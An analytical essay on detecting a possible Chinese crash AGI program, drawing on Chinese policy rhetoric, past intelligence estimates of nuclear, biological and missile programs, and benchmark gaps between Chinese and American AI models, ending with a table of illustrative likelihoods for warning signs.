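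- When Qiushi's website summarized Qing Yuan's article on 27 November, it did not mention an intelligence explosion. It called for keeping AI under human control and for international cooperation, beginning with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also gave no official position for Qing Yuan.
- A week after the warning, Liu Wenqiang, the Party secretary of a state institute for the electronics industry, wrote in the Central Party School's newspaper that AI is still a tool. He said officials should not restrict it too much because of "subjective" fears about losing control.

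Another possible explanation is that *Qiushi*'s editors wanted to prepare Party members for an AI agreement with the United States, or to show foreign governments that China takes the risk seriously. Xi met the American president three days after the article came out, and the Americans said afterwards that the two had agreed on joint guardrails for AI.

The article is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy, and according to jacquesthibs, it did not call for slowing AI down. It could still be an early sign of a change. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi, and that ideas from scientists and other intellectuals help shape it. The case for a policy change would be much stronger if Xi repeated the warning, if it appeared on required study lists, or if ministries began to limit the training of advanced models.

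Urgent language was easier to find in the military press. On 25 November, Zhang Xicheng wrote in the armed forces' newspaper that China had no choice but to strive to be first in "intelligentized" warfare, and compared the task to a quiz in which the fastest contestant gets to answer. The article never mentions AGI. It is about drones, data links and commanders who use new equipment in old ways, though these lines would sound like a race to AGI if quoted alone.

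### Mobilization phrases

Some Chinese phrases sound like orders for a crash program. The "new whole-nation system" (*xinxing juguo tizhi*), which Johnson translates as "new national system", means concentrating the country's resources on a task under state leadership. Chinese writers have long used "whole-nation system" for the state's Olympic training as well as its nuclear weapons program.

The "new" version was in wide use before the current AI boom. A Beijing Institute of Technology study guide from October 2022 lists a meeting that September at which Xi called for a better whole-nation system for "key core technologies" in general. ChatGPT came out nearly three months after the meeting. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei applied the phrase to AI, listing it last among five Chinese advantages, after electricity, industry, places to use AI, and data. Yang praised the system for preventing wasteful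 duplication and supporting long-term basic research, but the phrase could also be used to justify something more drastic, such as merging every leading lab.

"Two bombs, one satellite" has become even more common. It refers to a real crash program, but in 2021 the Party included its "spirit" in an official list of 46 inspiring examples from Party history, and officials can now use it to praise almost any difficult scientific work. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places China's approach to AI in a long tradition of treating science as a main engine of development and state-building. In that tradition, comparing a project to the bomb may be little more than a polite way of calling it important. The comparison can also be a request for money, as it probably was when Zhu Songchun made it for BIGAI.

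These phrases are weak evidence of a crash program because officials use them often whether or not one exists. Suppose officials use one of them in 95 percent of crash programs and 90 percent of ordinary industrial policies. Hearing it would raise the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to only about 5.3 percent.

The phrase "extraordinary measures" may be losing its force in the same way. The Five-Year Plan uses it for efforts to overcome export controls, which Chan believes include a real crash program in semiconductors. Three months later, Yang used nearly the same words about China's AI development in general.

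### Boasts, borrowed words and silence

Leaders may talk about AGI to encourage investors, impress other governments or reassure citizens that China isn't falling behind, even if they have no program to build it. Local officials may put a fashionable foreign term in the title of an ordinary plan to get Beijing's attention. An analyst can therefore learn little from talk of AGI unless it commits someone to do something.

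Silence about AGI is also hard to interpret. The AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, but this more likely reflects a change of emphasis than the start of a cover-up, since, as Chan points out, founders and state institutes discuss AGI openly.

If ministries, provinces, companies and university journals all stopped using the term "AGI" within a month, someone had probably told them to. If this would happen in 20 percent of crash programs and 1 percent of other cases, observing it would raise the probability of a program from 5 percent to about 51 percent. Before drawing that conclusion, an analyst would need to check that writers hadn't switched to another word, such as "superintelligence".

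The most telling statement would be an order that is hard to explain as ordinary policy. It would define the goal clearly, for example as a system that can do the work of the best human researchers, and set a deadline. It would also name the people in charge and tell ministries and companies to supply staff and chips even if their other work suffered. China's bomb program had a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai from 1962. A similar body for AGI, with the power to overrule ministries, would be much stronger evidence than any number of speeches about the spirit of the bomb builders.

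Beijing would probably keep an order to start a crash AGI program secret, but the officials carrying it out might leave public traces. A provincial notice could cite an unpublished central document, or a minister's biography could list a seat on an unfamiliar commission. Analysts might learn more from these routine documents than from major speeches on AI.

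## Past crash weapons programs that were detected or missed

Analysts have no past AGI program to test these signs on, but they can study secret nuclear and biological weapons programs. Historians and inspectors later learned what many of those programs were doing, and can compare it with what foreign analysts believed at the time.

### The German bomb

During the Second World War American officials feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German physicists were leaders in research on fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb, and German armies had captured important laboratories abroad. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also took charge of finding out how far the Germans had got. His staff searched scientific journals, questioned scientists who knew German colleagues, and got help from British codebreakers.

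Much of the evidence pointed to a small German effort. Germany let its physicists publish on subjects that American censors kept out of print, and the codebreakers read thousands of German messages without finding good evidence of a bomb project. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues describe in *Book Review Roundtable* how Groves and others dismissed the publications as a trick and took the lack of evidence as a sign of good security. Webster reasons similarly about the military complex near Beijing.

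The Americans changed their minds about the German bomb program only after a team called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe and found direct evidence. In November 1944, it found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany would not get a bomb. By spring 1945, it had good evidence that the Germans were still doing basic research. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but this doesn't fit what Alsos found.

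The false alarm about a German atomic bomb did little harm to the intelligence effort, since the Allies already meant to destroy the German army and government. But it had helped start the Manhattan Project, which continued at full speed after the alarm passed.

### The Manhattan Project seen from Moscow

Soviet intelligence detected the Allied bomb effort as early as autumn 1941, when its agents in Britain reported that British scientists thought a uranium bomb was feasible. In early 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov separately noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that spring. The CSET watchboard lists this sign as the "disappearance" of researchers, and in this case it correctly indicated a weapons program.

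Moscow was slow to act on the warning. The security chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected that some of the reports were planted, and in 1943 the government set up only a small laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima. According to Burr (2009), spying on the American project saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its bomb.

### The Soviet bomb

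The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury lists the American estimates that came before it:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

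The analysts' estimates thus became more precise but less accurate over time. Burr adds that a CIA office repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible. They turned to uranium because they thought they could measure the supply. The United States controlled nearly all the rich ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. In June 1947, the analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

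They had much better evidence from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany. In December 1946 an engineer reported that the plant had begun making metallic calcium for the Soviet Union. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts on the case, describes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* how they checked for innocent explanations by asking engineers and companies who else used the metal. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a *year* for non-atomic uses. The Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to the purity needed to make uranium metal. A source inside the plant then supplied papers showing that three rail cars of it had gone to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where captured and recruited German scientists were working on uranium.

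Few signs in this history had a higher likelihood ratio, since hardly anyone without a nuclear program would order so much pure calcium. The quantity also indicated the program's size. It was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and the analysts thought the Soviets were planning two large plutonium reactors. But the ore estimate was too low for that much uranium. The analysts trusted it and concluded that the program was going badly. Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris", because nobody had considered that the Soviets might know their own uranium supply better than the Americans did.

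The analysts assumed that in June 1947 the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942, and would advance from there at the American pace. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test. Adding that to June 1947 gives January 1950, the earliest date in the June estimate.

American experience appears to have been a valid guide to at least the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, although Steury argues that it did not provide a valid timeline for the Soviet program. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first test gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual Soviet test. The close match is partly luck, since the Soviets had worse ore but also had stolen information and knew that a bomb would work. Even so, analysts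 got the earliest date wrong mainly because they started counting too late.

The ore shortage also mattered less than the analysts thought. In mid-1949 they believed that the Soviets probably had 850 tons of uranium. They assumed that reactors could produce 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton, which comes to 170 to 340 kilograms, and the Nagasaki bomb had used about 6. A shortage would have limited the number of Soviet bombs much more than it delayed the first one. Consistent with this, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to President Truman, raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile because the agency had found that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought, but did not change its dates for the first bomb.

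Beliefs about Soviet industry helped put the most probable date as late as 1953. Steury thinks the analysts expected Western export controls to starve Soviet laboratories of equipment. Groves predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes what American industrialists told him in 1945. A DuPont official said Soviet mechanics were so poor that they let machinery "pound itself to death". DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford, Washington. A Union Carbide executive thought a plant to enrich uranium by gas diffusion would take them at least ten years.

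The United States had built both kinds of plant, and Groves assumed the Soviets would have to copy the whole effort. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the estimate of four or five years was the relevant one, and it was much more accurate.

Several American scientists and diplomats predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Officials largely ignored the scientists, partly because many of them also wanted international control of atomic energy. As late as July 1950, months after the British had arrested the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, the CIA still did not believe that espionage had helped the Soviet project.

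The United States did detect the Soviet test quickly. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. The United States could tolerate so many false alarms because scientists could check each one without provoking anybody. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

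After this miss, analysts overestimated the Soviet arsenal. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* quotes an estimate that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs available in 1950, but it actually had no stockpile of ready weapons.

### China, 1964

Fifteen years later, American analysts made a similar mistake about China. Satellite photographs taken in August 1964 convinced them that a facility at Lop Nor, in the western desert, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But they thought China didn't have enough material for a bomb, so on 26 August the agencies jointly estimated that a test would probably not come before 1965. China tested a bomb on 16 October.

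The analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were watching a suspected reactor, but China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. The analysts thought that plant was not yet producing enough. As in the Soviet case, they let a doubtful estimate of material outweigh direct evidence that the rival was getting ready. The warning was still useful, since Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly in late September that a test might come soon.

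Analysts had been right for years that China wanted a bomb, but they got its first test wrong. The thesis *Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs* calls this a failure because of the error about the test, though the verdict depends on which of the two judgments is being assessed.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological program was much harder to detect. In the 1950s American analysts suspected, mainly because of a report based on German wartime files, that the Soviets were testing germ weapons on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea. Photographs taken in 1957 showed more than 150 buildings, a walled area that looked like a laboratory, and what seemed to be five test sites.

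*The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a 1965 article by Lexow and Hoptman in the CIA's journal, explains why the analysts then came to doubt this. The layout for measuring how germs spread did not resemble those at American proving grounds, the photographs showed no proper airstrip, and people seemed to be living downwind on a neighboring island. The article also argues that an advanced program should have come to light by then, as the Soviet nuclear and chemical programs had, and concludes that there was no firm evidence of an offensive program.

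The island really was a test site. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the program to 1928 and says Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, just before they signed a treaty banning such weapons. The program grew to 40 to 50 research and production facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization.

Some American officials became suspicious. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1980s booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused Moscow of keeping an offensive program in violation of the treaty. But American and British officials didn't get an inside account until October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain.

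The United States may have encouraged the Soviet program by accident. After it gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, a double agent told the Soviets that the American program was continuing in secret. Leitenberg found nothing in Soviet Central Committee documents to show whether this lie affected the decision to expand.

### Iraq, 1991 and 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong. Western analysts looked for purchases of parts for *centrifuges*, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iraq was buying some of these parts, but it had put much more effort into *calutrons*, which enrich uranium with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then largely abandoned them as wasteful. Much of the design was public, and Iraq could make many of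 the parts itself.

Inspectors learned of the calutrons from a defector after the war, and in June 1991 they photographed Iraqi trucks carrying the equipment away. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a true crash program to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring. The war stopped this work, and foreign governments did not learn of it until 1995.

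In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Their main evidence included Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Energy Department specialists pointed out that the tubes had the same dimensions as those in an artillery rocket Iraq already made, and that their walls were thicker than a good centrifuge would need. The department still accepted, based on other evidence, that the program had restarted, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

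After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991. The secrecy of the tube purchases had been weak evidence of a nuclear program, because sanctions gave Iraq a reason to hide them whatever the tubes were for. American experts had also found another use that fit the tubes very well, but the majority discounted it. In the Bitterfeld case, analysts had looked hard for another use for the calcium and found none that fit.

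The agencies had missed Iraq's earlier program, so they had reason to fear missing another. The political scientist Cullen Nutt argues that agencies generally react this way to a major failure. In his main comparison, summarized in *Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019), Israel failed to notice Libya's nuclear program before Libya gave it up in 2003, and was then quick to suspect that Syria was building a reactor. The CIA, embarrassed over Iraq, had similar information about Syria but was slow to draw the same conclusion. Even after Israel supplied photographs from inside the building in 2007, American officials had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program.

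Bakich doubts that missing one threat generally makes intelligence agencies quicker to believe in the next. American agencies missed the September 11 attacks but remained skeptical afterward that Iraq was working with al Qaeda.

### Do analysts usually overestimate or underestimate?

Famous cases can't show how often analysts are wrong, because people remember failures more than successes. Three researchers have tried to measure the whole record, and their results seem to conflict.

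Alexander Montgomery examined American intelligence on 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons. Koch writes in *Weapons grade* that the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on the same research, states in its abstract that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, and attributes this mainly to the influence of policy.

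Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. In Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while those of the continental European services were wrong half the time. Bollfrass also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West German intelligence had still found no proof in 1985 that Israel had nuclear weapons.

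Miller (2021) scored 199 American assessments of whether countries intended to seek nuclear weapons, made between 1957 and 1966, and found that nearly 80 percent were correct. The errors changed a great deal over time. The percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* imply these totals:

| Period | Assessments | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
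| 1957–58 | 43 | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 135 | 8 | 13 |

In 1957–58 analysts would have been more accurate if they had always predicted that a country would not seek weapons, which was true in 25 of 43 cases. They were also overconfident, since only 6 of the 14 predictions they called certain were correct. By the 1960s they were much more accurate and missed programs somewhat more often than they raised false alarms.

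These studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different things. Montgomery counted countries and asked whether the United States had overestimated their capabilities, so a real program that advanced more slowly than analysts expected counts as an overestimate. Montgomery's sample also leaves out countries that never tried to build a weapon, which are often easy to judge correctly. Bollfrass counted each estimate separately, so one country could add many correct answers over the years. Miller scored assessments of intentions, so analysts were rated correct in 13 of 15 assessments of China even though they got the date of its first test wrong.

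Bollfrass and Montgomery do disagree about North Korea. Bollfrass considers it underestimated, while Montgomery lists it as overestimated and in 2010 doubted American claims that it had an advanced uranium enrichment program. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. This supports Bollfrass's view, but it doesn't show how advanced the program was in 2002, when the Americans first warned about it.

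### What carries over to AGI

Chips now play much the same role that uranium did in the 1940s. Americans believe China is short of them, and an analyst who is sure of this might dismiss good evidence that a Chinese program is well advanced, much as the earlier analysts dismissed the calcium. When direct evidence conflicts with an estimate of supply, analysts should recheck the estimate.

Chips are also a much weaker constraint than uranium. Every nuclear bomb needs at least several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and have few civilian uses. AI chips have many ordinary uses. No particular number of them marks the point at which AGI becomes possible, and better training methods keep reducing the number needed for a given result.

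The Americans detected the first Soviet atomic test within days in 1949, even though their estimate of its most probable date was wrong by almost four years. Building AGI would not cause an explosion that rivals could detect. A state could keep the system on its own computers, and its rivals might miss both the preparations and the success. In this respect the Soviet biological weapons program is a closer match than any bomb program, because it was hidden in civilian institutes and foreign governments learned its true scale only from people who had worked in it. Insiders also gave the Soviets early warning of the Manhattan Project and revealed Iraq's calutrons. A defector or a spy may therefore be more useful for detecting an AGI program than better satellite images.

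Good Authority also found that intelligence was less accurate about large, complex nuclear programs, those that also produced energy, and those that relied heavily on imports. China's AI industry is similarly large, mostly civilian and dependent on foreign chips. Strict international inspections made nuclear estimates more accurate, but nobody inspects Chinese AI labs for signs of a secret program.

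Miller attributes the improvement in the 1960s to learning from earlier failures. New spy satellites don't explain it well, because much of it came in judgments about American allies that the satellites did not cover. Analysts watching for AGI have had no such chance to learn, so their early judgments may be closer in quality to those of 1957 than those of the 1960s.

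## Bomber gaps, missile gaps and claims of an AI gap

American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles were least accurate in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union was known to be building these weapons, but many officials and politicians wrongly came to believe that it would soon have far more of them than the United States. People who doubt that China is racing toward AGI now cite the episode as a warning. In the 1960s, though, the agencies that made these estimates predicted far too few Soviet missiles.

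### Bombers and missiles

Between 1955 and 1957, American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers, according to Raymond Garthoff's history of the estimates, which the CIA published. The analysts relied partly on the size of Soviet factories, which shows how many bombers a country could build but not how many it has ordered. They also assumed that Soviet planners wanted what American planners would have wanted. In 1954 they forecast 850 Soviet tankers by 1959, but the Soviet Air Force had no experience of refueling planes in flight and eventually acquired about 70.

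American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956, and the CIA used the photographs of aircraft factories to cut estimates of the Soviet bomber force. The "bomber gap" was gone by 1958, but by then officials were worried about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

Until early 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. Then the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The agencies moved the date to 1958 or 1959 and began forecasting hundreds of missiles.

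Soviet ICBM tests then stopped for a long period in 1958–59. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems, but the Air Force thought the Soviets had solved them and were already deploying it. In 1961 photographs from the new Corona satellites showed that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of the missiles and were waiting for a better model.

These forecasts from Garthoff's history show how the error changed direction:

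| Date of forecast | What analysts forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | 150 at most |
| December 1957 | ICBMs by mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| June 1961 | ICBMs by mid-1964 | Up to 400 | 209 |
| October 1963 | ICBMs by 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | ICBMs by mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | ICBMs by mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

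### Why the errors ran in both directions

In the 1950s, analysts had little information and leaned toward the worst case. They thought an underestimate could lead to defeat in a war, while an overestimate would only lead to overspending on defense. Garthoff objects that this reasoning treated Soviet plans as fixed, when Moscow might respond to whatever the United States built.

Institutional interests mattered too. The Air Force, which would operate the new American bombers and most of the missiles, gave the highest figures. In June 1961 it forecast up to 1,150 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1965, more than five times the true number. The Army and Navy gave the lowest figures and were closest to the truth, but they also had an interest, because they competed with the Air Force for money. A service's interest in an estimate is a reason to check it, but doesn't show whether the estimate is right.

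Garrison Lovely writes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that claims of a missile gap also helped John F. Kennedy win the 1960 presidential election and justified a massive military buildup. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four ICBMs and the United States had dozens.

Analysts made the later underestimates because of a different assumption, that Moscow wanted only the missiles it needed to deter an attack and that a few hundred would be enough. But the United States also wanted deterrence, and it had decided to build more than 1,000. Even the Air Force, dissenting in 1964, forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by 1970.

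During the missile gap, American analysts overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missile force and underestimated its medium-range one. In 1960, they forecast hundreds of ICBMs that didn't exist but expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium-range missiles. The Soviets built 709. The analysts cared most about missiles that could reach the United States, while Soviet leaders were also worried about NATO forces and American bases near their borders. Analysts of Chinese AI could likewise overestimate China's work on giant language models and underestimate its work on robots.

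### Team B

By the mid-1970s critics had good reason to think the agencies were too complacent about Soviet missiles. In 1976 George Bush, then director of central intelligence, let a panel of outside critics called Team B see the same secret data as the official analysts and write a rival estimate. It concluded that within ten years the Soviets might expect to gain enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

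Garthoff finds that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviets had 235. It also expected a mobile missile defense system that never appeared. It described a relentless military buildup, but Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and did not raise it for the next nine years. Ten years after Team B's report, Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament. Team B also found no evidence of a Soviet system for tracking submarines without sound, and it considered this lack of evidence ominous.

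Garthoff had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and later helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, so he was not a neutral judge, but the numbers support him. Team B overcorrected for an earlier miss, as American agencies later did over Iraq. Its failure doesn't show that outside review is useless, because its members were chosen for being more skeptical of Soviet aims than the official analysts. Nobody on the panel was likely to argue that the official estimates were already too high.

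### The call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Under this proposal, Congress would let the government sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders.

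The commission's evidence on China mostly concerned industrial policy. The commission cited the 2017 AI plan, a new Party commission for science and technology, and an estimate that state-led investment in chips had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. It also found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. None of this shows that China had started a race to AGI, and an analyst would expect nearly all of it from a government that wanted a strong technology industry.

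Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He also noted that China's 2017 target of a 1-trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030 was only slightly more ambitious than ordinary market forecasts. If Chinese leaders had expected AGI by then, they would presumably have expected much faster growth.

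Lovely also found technical mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. More seriously, the commission defined AGI both as matching human ability and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so a program with that goal would have no clear test of success.

Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. A better defense is the commission's own reasoning that the country leading in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power in its favor. If AGI is such a technology, the United States might want to build it first even if China isn't trying yet. But that argument for an American program applies whatever China does, so it doesn't support Helberg's claim about what China was doing. Chan later contradicted that claim, telling a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy, not to achieve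 AGI.

Lovely compares the commission's call to the missile gap. The comparison fits in one respect, since both times a claim about a rival's effort was used to justify a large American one without much evidence. Lovely claimed only that the commission had not shown a Chinese effort, and did not claim to know that there was none. The 1960s give reason for that caution, because by 1971 the Soviet Union had large numbers of the missiles it had lacked in 1961.

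Another claim that month was more like those of the 1950s. According to Lovely, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, argued in Washington that the United States faced a "compute gap". By the chip counts described earlier, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. OpenAI, like the Air Force, stood to gain from government support for a buildup.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

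The size of a gap depends on what people count. The Soviet Union passed the United States in number of ICBMs in 1969, but in 1980 the United States still had more long-range nuclear warheads, 9,200 to 6,000, because many of its missiles carried several. Measures of AI models differ for similar reasons.

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between the leader reaching a certain score and the follower matching it. Using general benchmark scores, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, which users cannot download.

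Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar answers only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led by about 12 weeks among models that anyone can download.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing office, judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about two months behind. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

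Developers can train for public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in their training data, but private tests are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, likewise put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance.

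Chinese models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6-7 months behind in hacking. That July, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

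A low hacking score doesn't always show a lack of ability. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately made that model worse at writing working attacks before releasing it. This can't explain the lag Barry measured, because that lag was in a different company's model.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, but the tests don't suggest he was far off. Barry's result is at the low end of Amodei's range. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

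A lag can also shrink when the follower is no closer in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It finds that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can, and that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is the time that closed models need to improve by that factor:

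lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If closed models began doubling every 2.75 months and stayed 1.74 times ahead, the lag would fall to 2.2 months. An analyst who saw only the two lags might think China was catching up quickly.

None of these measures would reveal a model that a lab or a secret state program kept to itself.

### Distillation

Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. Even if it has narrowed that much, China may not have started a crash program, because distillation could also explain the change.

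A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs chips and a good model to start from, but it can skip many of the experiments the leading lab paid for. An ordinary company could stay within a few months of the leaders this way, as long as it could keep using their models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

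Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, disputes claims that most Chinese AI advances come from distilling American models or stealing American technology. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and American labs distill models too. These facts show that Chinese labs can innovate, but they don't show how much those labs also copy. Chan's view that distillation explains part of their progress fits the evidence better than either extreme.

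The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could help explain Kimi K3's lag in hacking. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a lab that trained on their models' answers would have fewer examples to learn from. However, Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

A better test would come if American labs managed to cut off Chinese access to their models. If distillation is the main reason the gap is small, the gap should grow over the following months. Evidence of distillation can't rule out a crash program, because a state in a hurry would copy American models too. Copying would not easily explain a Chinese model that could do something no American model could, but a private company might build such a model without state help.

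## Telling a crash program from industrial policy and commercial competition

If a Chinese model outperformed every American one, analysts could not tell from that alone who had ordered it. Most other signs are just as ambiguous on their own, so analysts have to combine them and compare a crash program with two innocent explanations: industrial policy and a *commercial race*, in which companies compete to build the best AI with little direction from the state.

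### The list

The percentages in this table are illustrative judgments, not measurements. Each is the chance that a sign would appear within about two years if that explanation were true.

| Sign | Crash program | Industrial policy | Commercial race | Visible to outsiders? | Seen in China by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials move top researchers from rival companies into one project | 50% | 4% | 1% | Partly | No |
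| The state forces leading labs to merge | 30% | 3% | 1% | Easily | No |
| Many leading researchers stop publishing at once | 40% | 4% | 4% | Partly | No known case |
| AI staff need approval to travel abroad | 90% | 60% | 10% | Partly | Yes |
| Officials limit exports of the best models | 70% | 50% | 5% | Easily | Proposed in October |
| All leading labs withhold new models, even from Chinese customers | 30% | 1% | 1% | Easily | No |
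| Rich companies lose chips to a user with no obvious revenue | 60% | 3% | 1% | Partly | No known case |
| Companies rush to buy or rent chips | 80% | 70% | 95% | Easily | Yes |
| Officials cut power to other users to supply one AI site | 25% | 2% | 1% | Partly | No known case |
| State funds invest in many AI companies | 70% | 80% | 20% | Easily | Yes |
| A state fund gives one lab tens of billions of yuan and asks for no return | 35% | 2% | 1% | Partly | No known case |
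| Officials use mobilization phrases about AI | 95% | 90% | 50% | Easily | Yes |
| An order sets an AGI goal, a deadline and a chain of command | 90% | 2% | 1% | Rarely | No known case |

Five of the thirteen signs have appeared in China, counting the proposed export limits. Each of these five is at most 1.5 times as likely under a crash program as under industrial policy, while each of the other eight is at least ten times as likely.

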